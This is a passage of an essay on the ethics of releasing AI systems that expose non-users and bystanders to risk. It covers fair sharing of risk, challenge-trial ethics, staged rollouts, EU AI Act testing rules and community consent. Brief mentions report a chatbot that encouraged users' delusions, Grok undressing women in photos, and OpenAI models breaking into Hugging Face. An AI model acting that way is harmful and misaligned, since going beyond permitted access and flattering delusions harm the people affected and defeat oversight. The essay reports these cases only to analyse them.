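Within rich countries, the people who use AI tend to be better off already. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that 37% of people used generative AI in 2025, with higher rates among those with more income and education. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports an even larger difference by age, with 68% of people aged 16 to 24 using it, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74.

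How much people use AI is only a rough guide to how much they benefit from it. A patient may benefit from her doctor's software without ever using a chatbot, while someone who uses one regularly may get only wrong answers, stated confidently. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services. Poor electricity supply, missing skills and weak institutions all make this harder.

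Much less is known about who bears the burdens. There is little systematic data even on how common AI's harms are, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases, such as the British housing benefit claimants and the women in Grok's pictures.

Automated cars could plausibly shift crash risk from some road users to others, but no crash data confirm this. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent for an automated car that, when it is in the middle lane between a lorry and a small car, moves towards the small car because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Goodall also considers a car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a collision. If people on low incomes mostly own the small, cheap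 cars, they would have more than their share of the crashes, although the programmers meant only to improve safety.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting everyone concerned by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations. The most troubling is exposure without benefit or any part in the decision, and the wrongly flagged housing claimants come close to it. Women as a group fit it less well, because many of them use AI and gain from it. But women get almost no benefit from the feature that undresses people, and they bear most of its harm.

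*2bn still offline as AI era takes off* (Bika, 2026) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, but only 32% in low-income ones. A farmer with no internet connection misses most of what AI offers, but he is probably also less exposed to several of its dangers, since he has no computer to break into, few photographs online and no driverless taxis on his road. His main complaint may be that he is excluded from the benefits. The gap between who benefits from AI and who is exposed to its risks is clearest for people whose employer, landlord, government or classmates use it on them.

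### Better off than what?

Whether a system works to a person's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Hansson's lower class is slightly better off than it would be outside society, but nearly any system meets that standard. A non-user who loses 40 to an AI system still has roads, hospitals and clean water. If a developer may count those against her loss, the requirement that she benefit rules out almost nothing, and whether the system is acceptable depends on what counts as equitable.

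Comparing the release with no release is stricter, and gives the loss of 40. But a careless developer can still pass this test. Suppose that better safeguards would cut a non-user's risk from four in a million to one in a million, but would slow the system, making it worth 5 less to each user. Each user would then gain 85 and each non-user would lose 10. Compensating non-users in full would cost each user 2.50, leaving her with 82.50, compared with 80 after full compensation under the original system. The expected number of non-users harmed would fall from eight to two. The original release with a payment of 41 would still pass a comparison with no release, even though an alternative that was better for nearly everyone was available.

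Iterative deployment makes the choice of baseline harder, because each version can become the baseline for the next. Suppose the first version leaves a non-user 40 units worse off than she would be with no deployment, and the second leaves her 30 units worse off. Measured from the first version, the update is a benefit of 10 units. A developer who always measures from the previous version could truthfully say that every update benefited her, even though she would have been better off if no version had been released.

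The most defensible baseline for judging whether a release makes people worse off is the best alternative the developer could have chosen at the time, including a safer release or none. A developer can't justify its system by arguing that it makes nobody worse off because a rival would have released something just as dangerous. Otherwise, two careless companies could each justify themselves by pointing to the other.

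### Trading one kind of benefit for another kind of harm

Hansson's example of the two factories allows people to exchange unlike things, as any modern society must, but the exchange needs a common measure. In the example of users and non-users, that measure was the value placed on each person's harm, 10 million. With benefits of 800 million and about 16 people harmed, cost-benefit analysis approves the release if that value is below 50 million and rejects it if the value is higher. The release leaves non-users worse off whatever value is used, so on Hansson's account it needs something to offset their loss, and the value determines how much.

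Some harms may have no sensible price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for choosing how to deploy language models, divides failures into two groups. It counts a mistaken refund or an hour of wasted staff time as a cost in its calculation. It treats a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade", so the operator must keep the probability of such a harm below a fixed limit.

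This stops a developer from justifying a serious danger by adding up many small conveniences. It doesn't ensure fairness by itself, because the limit applies to the chance of failure per request, and a system could stay within it while most of the failures fell on the same few people. To protect them, the limit would have to apply to each person's risk, and somebody would have to decide where to set it, which again raises the difficulty Nozick and Hansson found with thresholds.

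A benefit must also be worth something to the person who receives it. A developer might offer non-users a free subscription in place of money. But 43% of older adults in the OECD's figures said they saw no need for AI, so the subscription would be worth little to many of them, just as air travel is worth little to Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path.

The more broadly a system is defined, the easier it is to find some benefit that seems to make up for a loss. xAI might tell a woman in one of Grok's pictures that AI will improve her medical care. Even if that is true, the improvement doesn't depend on letting strangers undress her in photographs. Traffic is different, since nobody could drive anywhere without imposing some risk on others. A risk should count as part of a beneficial system only if the benefits depend on it. Hansson doesn't state this condition outright, but without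 it a company could justify any danger by attaching it to a useful product.

### Can a fair share excuse a serious wrong to one person?

The user who makes the picture harms a particular woman on purpose rather than imposing a risk on her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses the difference between intentional and unintentional exposure to risk. No share in the benefits of AI gives him permission. Developers who put one person in serious danger without meaning to harm her raise a harder question.

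Suppose a woman tells a developer that her former husband is using its system to track her down, and that she has a 10% chance of being badly hurt unless the developer closes his account. At the value used above, the risk costs her a million. No ordinary benefit of AI is worth nearly that much, so Hansson's account already requires the developer to act. It protects her much better than averaging over all users would.

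But the developer could offer her more than a million and keep the account open, which would make her better off in money terms. If she freely accepted, that might be a bargain, though a grim one. If the developer simply sent the money, it would be forcing her to sell her safety. Steigleder would not consider keeping a violent man's subscription a sufficient reason for that, however much the developer paid her. Unlike the pedestrian, she can also refuse, because the developer knows who she is and can ask her. Sharing risks and benefits fairly can justify ordinary unavoidable risks, but it can't replace consent where a developer could ask for it.

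### Benefits that come later

Many of the benefits developers promise non-users, such as safer roads or new medicines, are in the future. Hansson's rule counts future benefits only if they reach the person exposed to the risk. A man of 85 whom a delivery robot might knock over this year may get nothing from a cure found in 2045, even if it helps many other people.

Uncertainty is a problem even for people who will live to see the benefits. Suppose that AI imposes a loss of 40 on each non-user but may bring her something worth 200 to her today. If the chance of that benefit is 25%, her expected gain is 50, which exceeds her loss. If the chance is 15%, her expected gain is only 30, which does not. She breaks even at 20%, and nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that figure. The developer, who wants to release, has an incentive to favour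 the higher estimate.

The World Bank's findings suggest that later benefits will also be spread unevenly and will take longer to reach places without reliable electricity or trained staff. So a developer can't assume that the people who bear the risks of today's systems will benefit from future ones. If it is confident that they will, it could pay them the 40 now and recover the money from the later gains.

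## Does it help that developers learn from the exposure?

What developers learn from an accident mostly benefits people who encounter later versions of the system. Medical researchers also endanger some people to gain knowledge that will help others, and some of the people they endanger never joined the trial. A volunteer in a vaccine study may infect her husband, for example. Because research aims at knowledge from the start, bioethicists have had to ask how much risk that aim can justify.

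### A trial that could infect outsiders

In 2016, two American government research bodies received a proposal to deliberately infect healthy volunteers with Zika virus to test vaccines more quickly. Zika is mild in most adults but can badly damage a fetus. In an American registry of more than 400 pregnancies, 6% of infected women had a fetus or baby with birth defects, and 11% did when they were exposed in the first three months of pregnancy. A volunteer who went home too early could infect a partner through sex or a neighbour through a mosquito bite.

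The two bodies asked an independent panel for advice. *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017) concluded that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero. Third parties generally can't consent to such risks or protect themselves, and they may not know about them.

The panel thought malaria and dengue trials could meet this standard, because researchers can isolate volunteers until they test negative. With Zika, nobody knew how long isolation would have to last. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, but most trials of this kind confine people for no more than ten days. The panel considered admitting only women, so that participants could decide about contraception themselves and the trial would not depend on a man protecting a partner who might not know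 she was at risk. It judged the trial premature, partly because it doubted that vaccine developers needed it.

Two panel members, Palacios and Shah, later described how the case had changed. Their 2019 paper, *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, reported that most infected people can transmit Zika for only about 30 days. Outbreaks had also become too rare for an ordinary trial of a vaccine's effectiveness, which gave deliberate infection a clearer purpose. By 2023, researchers were discussing a Zika protocol that enrolled only women, according to the report of the *Fourth Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting*.

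The trial was easier to justify because of knowledge gained from other research before it exposed the volunteers' partners and neighbours. In iterative deployment, the developer often exposes people first and learns the size of the risk from what happens to them.

### How much risk may researchers impose?

*Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) says that existing research rules deal poorly with risks to bystanders, meaning anyone outside the study. Shah put it more bluntly in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, saying that "no one is on the hook" for these people.

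The Science article proposed making the agencies that fund research responsible for identifying two kinds of trials: those that pose a substantial risk to people who can't protect themselves, and those whose risks are contentious and whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. Experts from a national list would review each such trial and publish their opinion. This would be hard to copy for AI, because a large developer usually pays for its own tests and has no outside funder who could insist on a review.

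Holly Fernandez Lynch, who sat on the Zika panel, has since argued for a looser standard than near-zero risk. In American research, people who take part without consenting may typically face only minimal risk, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. American accident law allows any reasonable risk. In *Minimal or reasonable?* (2020), Fernandez Lynch makes a preliminary case that research risks are not different in kind from other risks. If so, the reasonable standard may be the better one, both for bystanders and for participants who haven't consented. At a 2021 workshop held by OHRP, the American office that oversees the protection of research subjects, she concluded that researchers may sometimes expose third parties to more than minimal risk without their consent.

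A driverless car that is no more dangerous than the human driver it replaces could pass either test. The tests can give different results for a first version whose failure rate nobody knows, because the developer can't show that its risk is minimal but can argue that the risk is reasonable given what it will learn. The reasonable standard is therefore more useful to developers, but it is also easier to abuse, since the value of a lesson is hard to check before anyone has learned it. Fernandez Lynch leaves open how often the two standards would lead to different decisions.

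SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, later gave more practical advice in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It recommended that the boards that approve human research also identify risks to people outside a study and try to minimize them, but only when those risks are more than minimal. It said the boards should consider how likely and serious a harm is, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly it follows from the research.

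Reparations for the Tuskegee study are a precedent for taking such third parties seriously. In the study, American government doctors observed the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men without treating them. From 1975, the government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease through the men.

SACHRP's advice is not binding. Steel noted in July 2026 that American research regulations still set no specific limit on risks to people outside a study and don't require their consent.

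SACHRP's advice counts some harms that happen through a participant's own choices. A man who overestimates how well an experimental drug protects him from HIV may take more risks and infect his partner, and a board may ask the researchers to counsel him better. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't treat every harm as someone else's responsibility merely because it happened through a user's actions.

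SACHRP also limits review to reasonably foreseeable harms, and it treats a harm as unforeseeable if it has never happened before and earlier work gives no reason to expect it. That is sensible for a review board, which can't examine a danger nobody has thought of. But AI developers release systems early partly to discover failures of this kind. They can foresee that something will go wrong but not what, so a board that considered only specific dangers would miss much of the risk.

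### Using people and putting them at risk

*Using, risking, and consent* (Walen, 2020) concludes that researchers can more often do without the consent of bystanders than that of volunteers, even when the risk is similar. Suppose a study could give a volunteer and her husband the same disease. Walen argues that the researcher uses the volunteer as a means, because the study produces its results through her, so the researcher must normally get her consent before exposing her to any substantial risk. The researcher may endanger her husband too, but doesn't use him as a means to the results.

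A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the person isn't there. A Zika trial would have no results without its volunteers, but it would have the same results and fewer problems without their partners and neighbours. Walen's distinction fits this case well and explains why a volunteer, but not a neighbour, may refuse for any reason.

This reasoning fits iterative deployment less well. A taxi company that only wants to carry passengers doesn't need pedestrians on the streets, but one that sends out cars to learn how they behave around pedestrians does, much as the Zika researchers need volunteers.

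If a person's exposure to the system produces the data, Walen's reason for not asking for her consent no longer applies. This is true even though the company only needs people near its cars and doesn't need any of them to get hurt. A researcher running a drug trial also hopes that no volunteer will fall ill, and he still has to ask them all for consent.

American research rules make a similar distinction. According to SACHRP, investigators who collect information about an outsider only to check whether she has been harmed don't make her a research subject. She may become one if they study her exposure as part of a systematic investigation. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes a borderline case. If researchers can't fully prevent an infection from spreading, they could monitor the surrounding area for it and check the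 genetic type of any strain they find. They would then be collecting data from a neighbour's illness, though they would prefer that no neighbour became ill.

Most AI releases have several purposes. Waymo, for example, sells rides and also improves its cars by studying how they drive. One way to judge such a release is to ask whether the rides would justify the risk even if the company learned nothing. If they would, pedestrians are in the same position as people on any other road, and what the company learns from its crashes is an added benefit. If the release is acceptable only because of what it will teach, the pedestrians are in effect research subjects, and the developer needs their consent or an unusually strong reason to proceed without it. Developers who defend early release as a way of finding failures need that consent or reason more often than they may realise.

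Hanser (2020), in *Risky research and bystander consent*, is right that we can't dismiss the idea that bystanders have strong rights against researchers just because they are bystanders. But Walen's distinction can't be all that matters. A company that keeps no record of the people its cars injure isn't using anyone to learn, yet it would be perverse to think better of it than of a company that studies every crash. Any pedestrian would rather encounter the second company's cars. The careless company commits a different wrong by continuing to impose a risk it could have reduced.

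### Why people object to tests

Many people do seem to judge testing more harshly than acting without a test. In a series of experiments reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate decisions. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a tube into a vein. In one version, he prints the precautions on the back of every doctor's badge. In another, he puts them on a poster in every treatment room. In a third, he randomly assigns patients to the badge or the poster and later adopts the more effective one for everybody.

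Participants often found the badge and the poster each acceptable but objected to comparing them. Meyer and her colleagues found this pattern across 16 studies with 5,873 participants and nine subjects, including the design of driverless vehicles. It was just as strong among people who knew more about science. Some participants seemed to think that a director needs consent to try something on half his patients but not to impose it on all of them. Others thought experts should already know what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

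Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, ran six modified versions, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the modified versions made substantial changes, such as replacing one question about the hospital with six. The effect looks real in the situations Meyer's team described, but it is uncertain how far it extends beyond them.

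It could explain part of the anger of the Chandler parents who objected to being part of a "beta test". But the car would have come just as close to their son if the company had launched it as a finished product. If people object to the word "test" itself, a company could avoid objections by testing less and sounding more confident, which would put everyone in more danger.

But this doesn't show that the parents were confused. In the hospital, both policies are acceptable without the comparison, and every patient gets one or the other. A new AI system may not be acceptable until somebody has tested it, and people who live near the test may not benefit from either version. They can object to the system itself, or to developers using their street to find its faults.

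### A release in stages

How much good can learning do? Suppose that a system has an unknown flaw that harms 1 in every 100,000 people exposed to it. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer plans to expose ten million people but starts with 300,000. On average, 3 of them will be harmed. The chance that at least one will be is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 1 − e^−3 ≈ 0.95.

If one victim is enough to reveal the flaw, the first stage has a 95% chance of finding it. Suppose the developer then makes a correction that cuts the rate of harm tenfold, to one in a million. The remaining 9.7 million exposures would harm another 9.7 people on average, for a total of 12.7. Without the correction, a release to ten million people would harm an average of 100.

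That is a very large benefit, even under somewhat pessimistic assumptions. In the 5% of cases where the first stage harms nobody, the developer carries on with the flawed system and harms about 97 people later. With these cases included, the average total is about 17 people harmed.

The benefit shrinks if the developer needs more than one victim to notice a flaw. When a car hits someone, an investigator can usually find out what the car did. But when a deluded man attacks a relative after months of talking to a chatbot, people may see a pattern only after several cases. The first stage has an 80% chance of revealing the flaw if the developer needs two victims to notice it, and a 58% chance if it needs three.

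A developer who cares only about the total number of victims would make the first stage longer. If one victim is enough to reveal the flaw, the average total is lowest, at about 15, when the first stage exposes roughly 457,000 people. This gives people who come later a better chance of being protected, but it raises the expected number of early victims from 3 to about 4.6.

Stopping quickly is better for both groups. If the developer notices the first victim at once and pauses the release, there is only one early victim, after 100,000 exposures on average, and the total falls to about 11. The planned size of the stage matters less than how quickly someone who can pause the release learns of a harm. OpenAI would have done badly on this measure in July 2026, when it noticed suspicious activity only after its models' break-in at Hugging Face was over.

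### Who goes first

The people in the first stage face a risk of 1 in 100,000, while those who come later face one in a million. If nobody knew beforehand who would go first, everyone could welcome the arrangement. Each of the ten million people would have a 3% chance of being early, and if the first stage reveals the flaw, her overall risk would be

0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 1 = 1.27 in a million,

compared with 10 in a million if the developer released the uncorrected system to everyone.

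In practice, companies choose where to start. A staged release exposes a resident of the first city to the same 1 in 100,000 risk as a general release, and is much worse for her than waiting for a safer version. Nearly all the benefit of the correction goes to people in other cities. She benefits only if she continues to encounter the system after it is corrected.

This matters more when the same people always go first. Suppose a developer launches five versions, each with a new flaw of the same size, and starts in the same city every time. By going first five times, its residents face a total risk of about 5 in 100,000, compared with 5 in a million for people elsewhere. On the fair-distribution account, the developer should rotate the starting city or give the first city something substantial in return. It should also have a better reason for choosing a city than weak local safety rules.

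### If volunteers could have taught the same lesson

Now suppose the developer could have found the flaw by paying testers who had agreed to the risk. The testers have 300,000 encounters with the system, which harms 3 of them on average. The developer corrects the flaw and releases the system to all ten million bystanders, harming 10 of them. The table compares the possibilities, assuming the first stage reveals the flaw.

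| What the developer does | Expected bystanders harmed | Expected testers harmed | Risk to the first bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the flawed system to everyone | 100 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Starts with 300,000 bystanders | 12.7 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Starts with bystanders and stops at the first victim | 10.9 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Starts with 300,000 encounters with testers | 10 | 3 | 1 in a million |

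If the testers are counted, 13 people are harmed, slightly more than the 12.7 harmed when bystanders go first, so someone who only adds up victims has no reason to prefer testers. But when testers go first, no bystander faces the uncorrected flaw, and the people who do face it chose to and were paid. The developer can't defend exposing bystanders by saying it needed to learn, because it could have learned the same thing from people who had agreed. To use that defense, it would have to show that recruiting testers was impossible or far too expensive.

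Recruiting enough testers might well be hard. If 3,000 of them each met the system 100 times, each would run a risk of about 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable if the harm is a bruise, but a risk of death that high is far above what healthy volunteers normally face. The Zika panel reported that deaths and life-threatening events together affected about 0.003% of healthy volunteers in early drug trials, a rate more than 30 times lower. It also found general agreement among ethicists that people who let researchers infect them shouldn't face potentially fatal or irreversible harm. A developer in this position should first look for a method that endangers nobody, such as a test track with dummies.

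Developers can also learn from testers only what those testers are able to reveal. A car company that wants to know whether its cars recognise white canes has to recruit cane users or imitate how they move. xAI could have found out whether Grok would undress people by testing it on photographs of volunteers, and would have learned nothing more from photographs of strangers. OpenAI learned a great deal about its long-running model by letting only its own staff use it.

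Some failures can't be found through studies with recruited participants or simulated conversations. No ethical researcher would recruit people with growing delusions, let a chatbot agree with them for months, and wait to see whether they attacked their relatives. Simulated conversations may reveal that a model encourages delusions, but they can't show what a real person will do afterwards. If a developer can learn about a danger only from actual use, it has a better reason than convenience to learn that way. Close monitoring and stopping early also become more important, because the people in danger can't look out for it themselves.

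### Conditions for experimenting on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because nobody can predict its effects well enough to judge it in advance. He adapts four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and being just.

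His conditions include most of what the staged example suggests. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The people in charge should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, expand the experiment deliberately, monitor it, and be willing to adapt or stop it. They should tell people about the experiment and let them influence it and withdraw from it. Risks and benefits should be distributed fairly, and anyone who causes harm should be able to reverse it or else compensate for it.

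Allowing learning only under such conditions is much more demanding than releasing a system and fixing what breaks. The condition about withdrawal is the hardest to meet for bystanders. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, describes the ability to stop or adjust a technology as an alternative to letting people withdraw. A pedestrian can withdraw only by staying indoors, so their protection has to come mostly from the company's readiness to take its cars off the road.

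American research rules are stricter about risk than van de Poel is. A review board may generally waive consent only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* adds that the research should be socially important and that low risk alone doesn't justify waiving consent.

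These rules don't normally govern a company testing its own product with its own money, but they make a useful comparison. In the staged example, asking all 300,000 people would be impracticable. It is less clear whether a 1 in 100,000 risk counts as minimal. If the harm is death, that is roughly the average American's risk of dying on the roads in a month, which is ordinary for a month but high for a single encounter. The developer also doesn't know the rate at the start. It would need 300,000 exposures without a victim to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, so it could not show that the rules allowed the experiment until it had run it.

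### What European law requires

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covered systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose or field of use, such as recruitment software. The developer must submit a plan to the authorities, and if they don't answer within 30 days, the plan may count as approved. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. The developer must report serious incidents, and must suspend the test if it can't deal with them immediately.

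Under Article 61, informed consent requires telling people, before they take part, what the test is for, how long it will last, how they can refuse or withdraw, and how they can ask the developer to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests do not need consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but those tests must not negatively affect the people in them.

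This protects decision subjects quite well. A job applicant can refuse to let an experimental program score her, and if she agrees and later regrets it, she can ask the employer to ignore the score. It does much less for bystanders. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so nobody has to ask for the consent of someone who is merely near the system. A bystander benefits indirectly when the authorities examine the plan or the developer suspends a dangerous test, but she can't withdraw, and an injury can't be undone the way a score might be.

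According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation amending the EU's AI rules appeared in its official journal on 24 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* describes it as widening access to real-world tests from 2 August. Wider testing makes the position of bystanders more important, especially when it involves machines that move among people.

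Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sees behind the Act a common willingness among legislators to tolerate some side effects in the early stages of a technology for the sake of later benefits, as they did at the beginning of the industrial revolution. That tolerance is easier to defend when the law requires developers to look for safer ways to learn before they expose anyone. Informed consent gives developers a reason to do this for the people in a test, who might refuse, but whoever approves the plan has to press them to do it for the people nearby.

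## Can a government or community agree on everyone's behalf?

When officials license a driverless car or approve a test plan, they decide on behalf of people nobody has asked. Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues that in a legitimate state the rules behind such decisions usually provide all the community permission a researcher needs.

Steel argues that a pedestrian and a downstairs neighbour can't both have a right to forbid whatever endangers them, but their community can decide how people may drive and how sturdy floors must be. In a democracy, it does this through elections, laws and officials who ultimately answer to voters. He concludes that a researcher who obeys those laws already has the community's permission and doesn't need a public meeting to obtain it again. He thinks such meetings can still improve a study or make it more respectful, but he would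 weigh those benefits against the cost and delay.

This permission doesn't replace a volunteer's own consent. Steel discusses a French trial of an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Every participant had to agree for himself, even though French law allowed the trial. By the same reasoning, a law that allows photo editing doesn't replace the consent of a woman whom a user wants Grok to undress in a photo. Community permission matters most for people like the pedestrian, whom a company can't practically ask.

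Steel argues that real democracies have authority over research even though they represent some groups badly, because nearly every policy affects such groups. If poor representation cancelled a state's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over traffic, taxes and food safety, and no actual government would have any authority left. He makes an exception only where a state is plainly indifferent or abusive towards a group.

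One writer compares people whose government can't speak for them to an unconscious patient with no known relatives. Doctors wait if the patient may soon wake up and the choice depends heavily on his values. They go ahead if delay is dangerous and almost anyone would want the treatment. Similarly, researchers could test cheap reflective roof coatings in a hot country with such a government, because hardly anyone wants to suffer from the heat. They should be much more hesitant if they don't know what a fair democratic process would decide.

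### Asking the community directly

Neuhaus (2018), in *Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals*, calls for more than legal compliance in such trials, which include releases of modified mosquitoes to control diseases such as dengue. People living nearby aren't legally research subjects, so informed consent rules don't protect them, much as they don't protect a pedestrian near a driverless car.

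Neuhaus thinks the decision should be collective, not made by companies, scientists and policymakers alone. She doesn't think researchers need each neighbour's consent, or that such consent would be enough. In a passage that Steel quotes, she argues that a collective decision gives residents authority over their own gardens and pets and the places where their children play. She proposes community advisory boards and forums in which residents deliberate. The result may go against some residents' wishes, but she thinks the process still treats them with respect.

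The Mice Against Ticks project has tried something close to this. It aims to release mice engineered to resist Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* reports that the researchers asked the islanders to govern the project from the start. After many town hall meetings, the boards of health appointed a steering committee for each island, each including a vocal sceptic. Most islanders preferred that all the edited DNA come from the mouse's own species, and the researchers adopted that plan. The islanders could therefore change the design as well as accept or reject it.

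It is harder to say who belongs to the community, and Resnik (2019) considers this question unsettled in *Two unresolved issues in community engagement for field trials*. *Mice Against Ticks* reports that summer residents and tourists increase the islands' population tenfold, but summer residents can vote on local matters only if they move there permanently. In high season, about nine in ten of the people near the mice would have no local vote.

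Steel thinks there is no natural way to limit who should have a say. The French trial could affect gay men who didn't take part, so perhaps they should have one. But antibiotic resistance could spread to anyone in France who has sex, so perhaps everyone should. He concludes that a democratic state is the best authority available because it hears from the widest range of people.

That is a good argument against giving one group exclusive control, but Neuhaus's proposal can work without exclusive control. A city can hold a forum on driverless taxis without settling whether every commuter from the next county belongs to the community. Residents could use the forum to voice their fears and press the company for changes, and a state agency could still make the final decision. For a chatbot available in most countries, though, a local forum could represent very few of the people affected.

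### Consultation without a veto

American rules for emergency research fall between Steel's position and Neuhaus's. A patient with a severe brain injury can't consent to a trial, and doctors may have to treat him before they can find anyone to decide for him. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* currently allows researchers to enroll such patients only if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study offers the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify the patients beforehand and no practicable way to do the study with consent.

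Before starting, the researchers must consult representatives of the place where the study will happen and of the group its patients will come from, and must publish the plan and its risks. They must publish the results afterwards, and an independent committee must monitor the data. If the researchers can't reach anyone with legal authority to consent, they must try, where feasible, to ask a family member whether he or she objects.

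When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the rule in 1996, it received questions about the limits of this consultation, including whether a community could veto a study. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* leaves the decision to the review board, which must listen to the community first. The board may respond by changing the study or trying to exclude a group from it. Tribal governments keep any power they already had to refuse research. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA distinguishes consultation from community consent and says that just informing elected officials isn't enough. It doesn't require researchers to offer an opt-out, such as a bracelet showing that the wearer refuses to take part.

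A local board can choose to give the community more influence. At UT Health San Antonio, the board first approves a study in principle and is likely to give final approval only if consultation shows a "positive consensus in the community".

The case for skipping consent is weaker for most AI releases than for emergency research, because a pedestrian isn't in an emergency that a driverless car might help her survive. Yet the emergency rules require disclosure, consultation and independent monitoring, while many AI developers can release a product without them. The rules' distinction between two communities would also be useful for AI. For a driverless taxi, these are the city and the people most likely to get hurt, such as those who use white canes. The FDA suggests identifying the group at risk from the records of the last 50 to 100 patients with the condition being studied. A developer could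 similarly study reports of crashes or abusive images to find out whom to consult.

### Does silence in the law count as permission?

Steel's argument suits medical research because governments have made detailed rules for it. Laws on AI have more gaps, and the absence of a law doesn't by itself show that the community consents, even if a developer can often do what the law doesn't forbid without legal penalty. Someone who doesn't know that there is anything to decide doesn't consent by staying silent, and the same should hold for legislatures. A legislature makes a decision when it debates banning a product and votes against the ban, but not when it has never heard of the product. Many cases lie in between, as when legislators know about a danger but can't agree on a bill.

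The developer could instead ask what the community would have decided, extending Steel's test for people whose government can't represent them. This works for an improved spelling checker, which hardly any democratic process would forbid, but it works badly for agents that act freely on the internet, because people disagree about whether the benefits justify the danger. As in Dworkin's painting example, even if a community would have agreed last year, that doesn't mean it did agree, or that it would agree after learning more.

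A regulator can make an actual decision, but it may not know enough to authorise a particular risk. A patient who hears nothing about a drug's main danger hasn't given informed consent to it. Similarly, a regulator's approval covers only dangers it had a fair chance to consider, which excludes any the company hid. The regulator can still knowingly approve a product with an uncertain failure rate if the company must report accidents and the regulator can stop the product.

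The Cruise case in California shows why the power to stop a deployment matters. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The permits had given Cruise legal permission to operate, but nobody could reasonably treat them as the community's agreement to risks that regulators didn't know about.

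### Early access for the American government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models. Developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified process. In early August, officials privately sent the detailed terms to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and don't plan to publish them.

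Early access could give officials information they badly need, but examining a model isn't the same as approving it. The framework is voluntary, so a developer who stays out breaks no law and, on Steel's argument, has the same community permission as one who takes part. That seems too generous when the state hasn't decided whether either developer's model is safe enough for the people it might harm.

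The government does have compulsory powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Since officials have shown they can stop a model, a developer might read their inaction as approval. But the public can't tell whether officials judged a model safe, found a problem but chose not to act, or ran out of time.

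This secrecy weakens Steel's argument in particular, because in Steel's view officials speak for the community only if they answer to it. Voters can't easily hold officials to terms they aren't allowed to read. There are good reasons to hide test results that might help someone build a weapon, but it is less clear why the terms of the whole arrangement should be secret.

An industry body would have even less authority to speak for third parties. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the one that American brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves. Developers would submit models for testing before release, and passing would eventually become a condition of release in the United States. Stanger objects that companies that create their own overseer also decide what it may review. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company did not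 consult or warn before abandoning fact-checking in January 2025. Hassabis's proposal could still produce better tests, but the companies would be giving themselves permission unless a public authority set the standard and could enforce it.

### California and its cities

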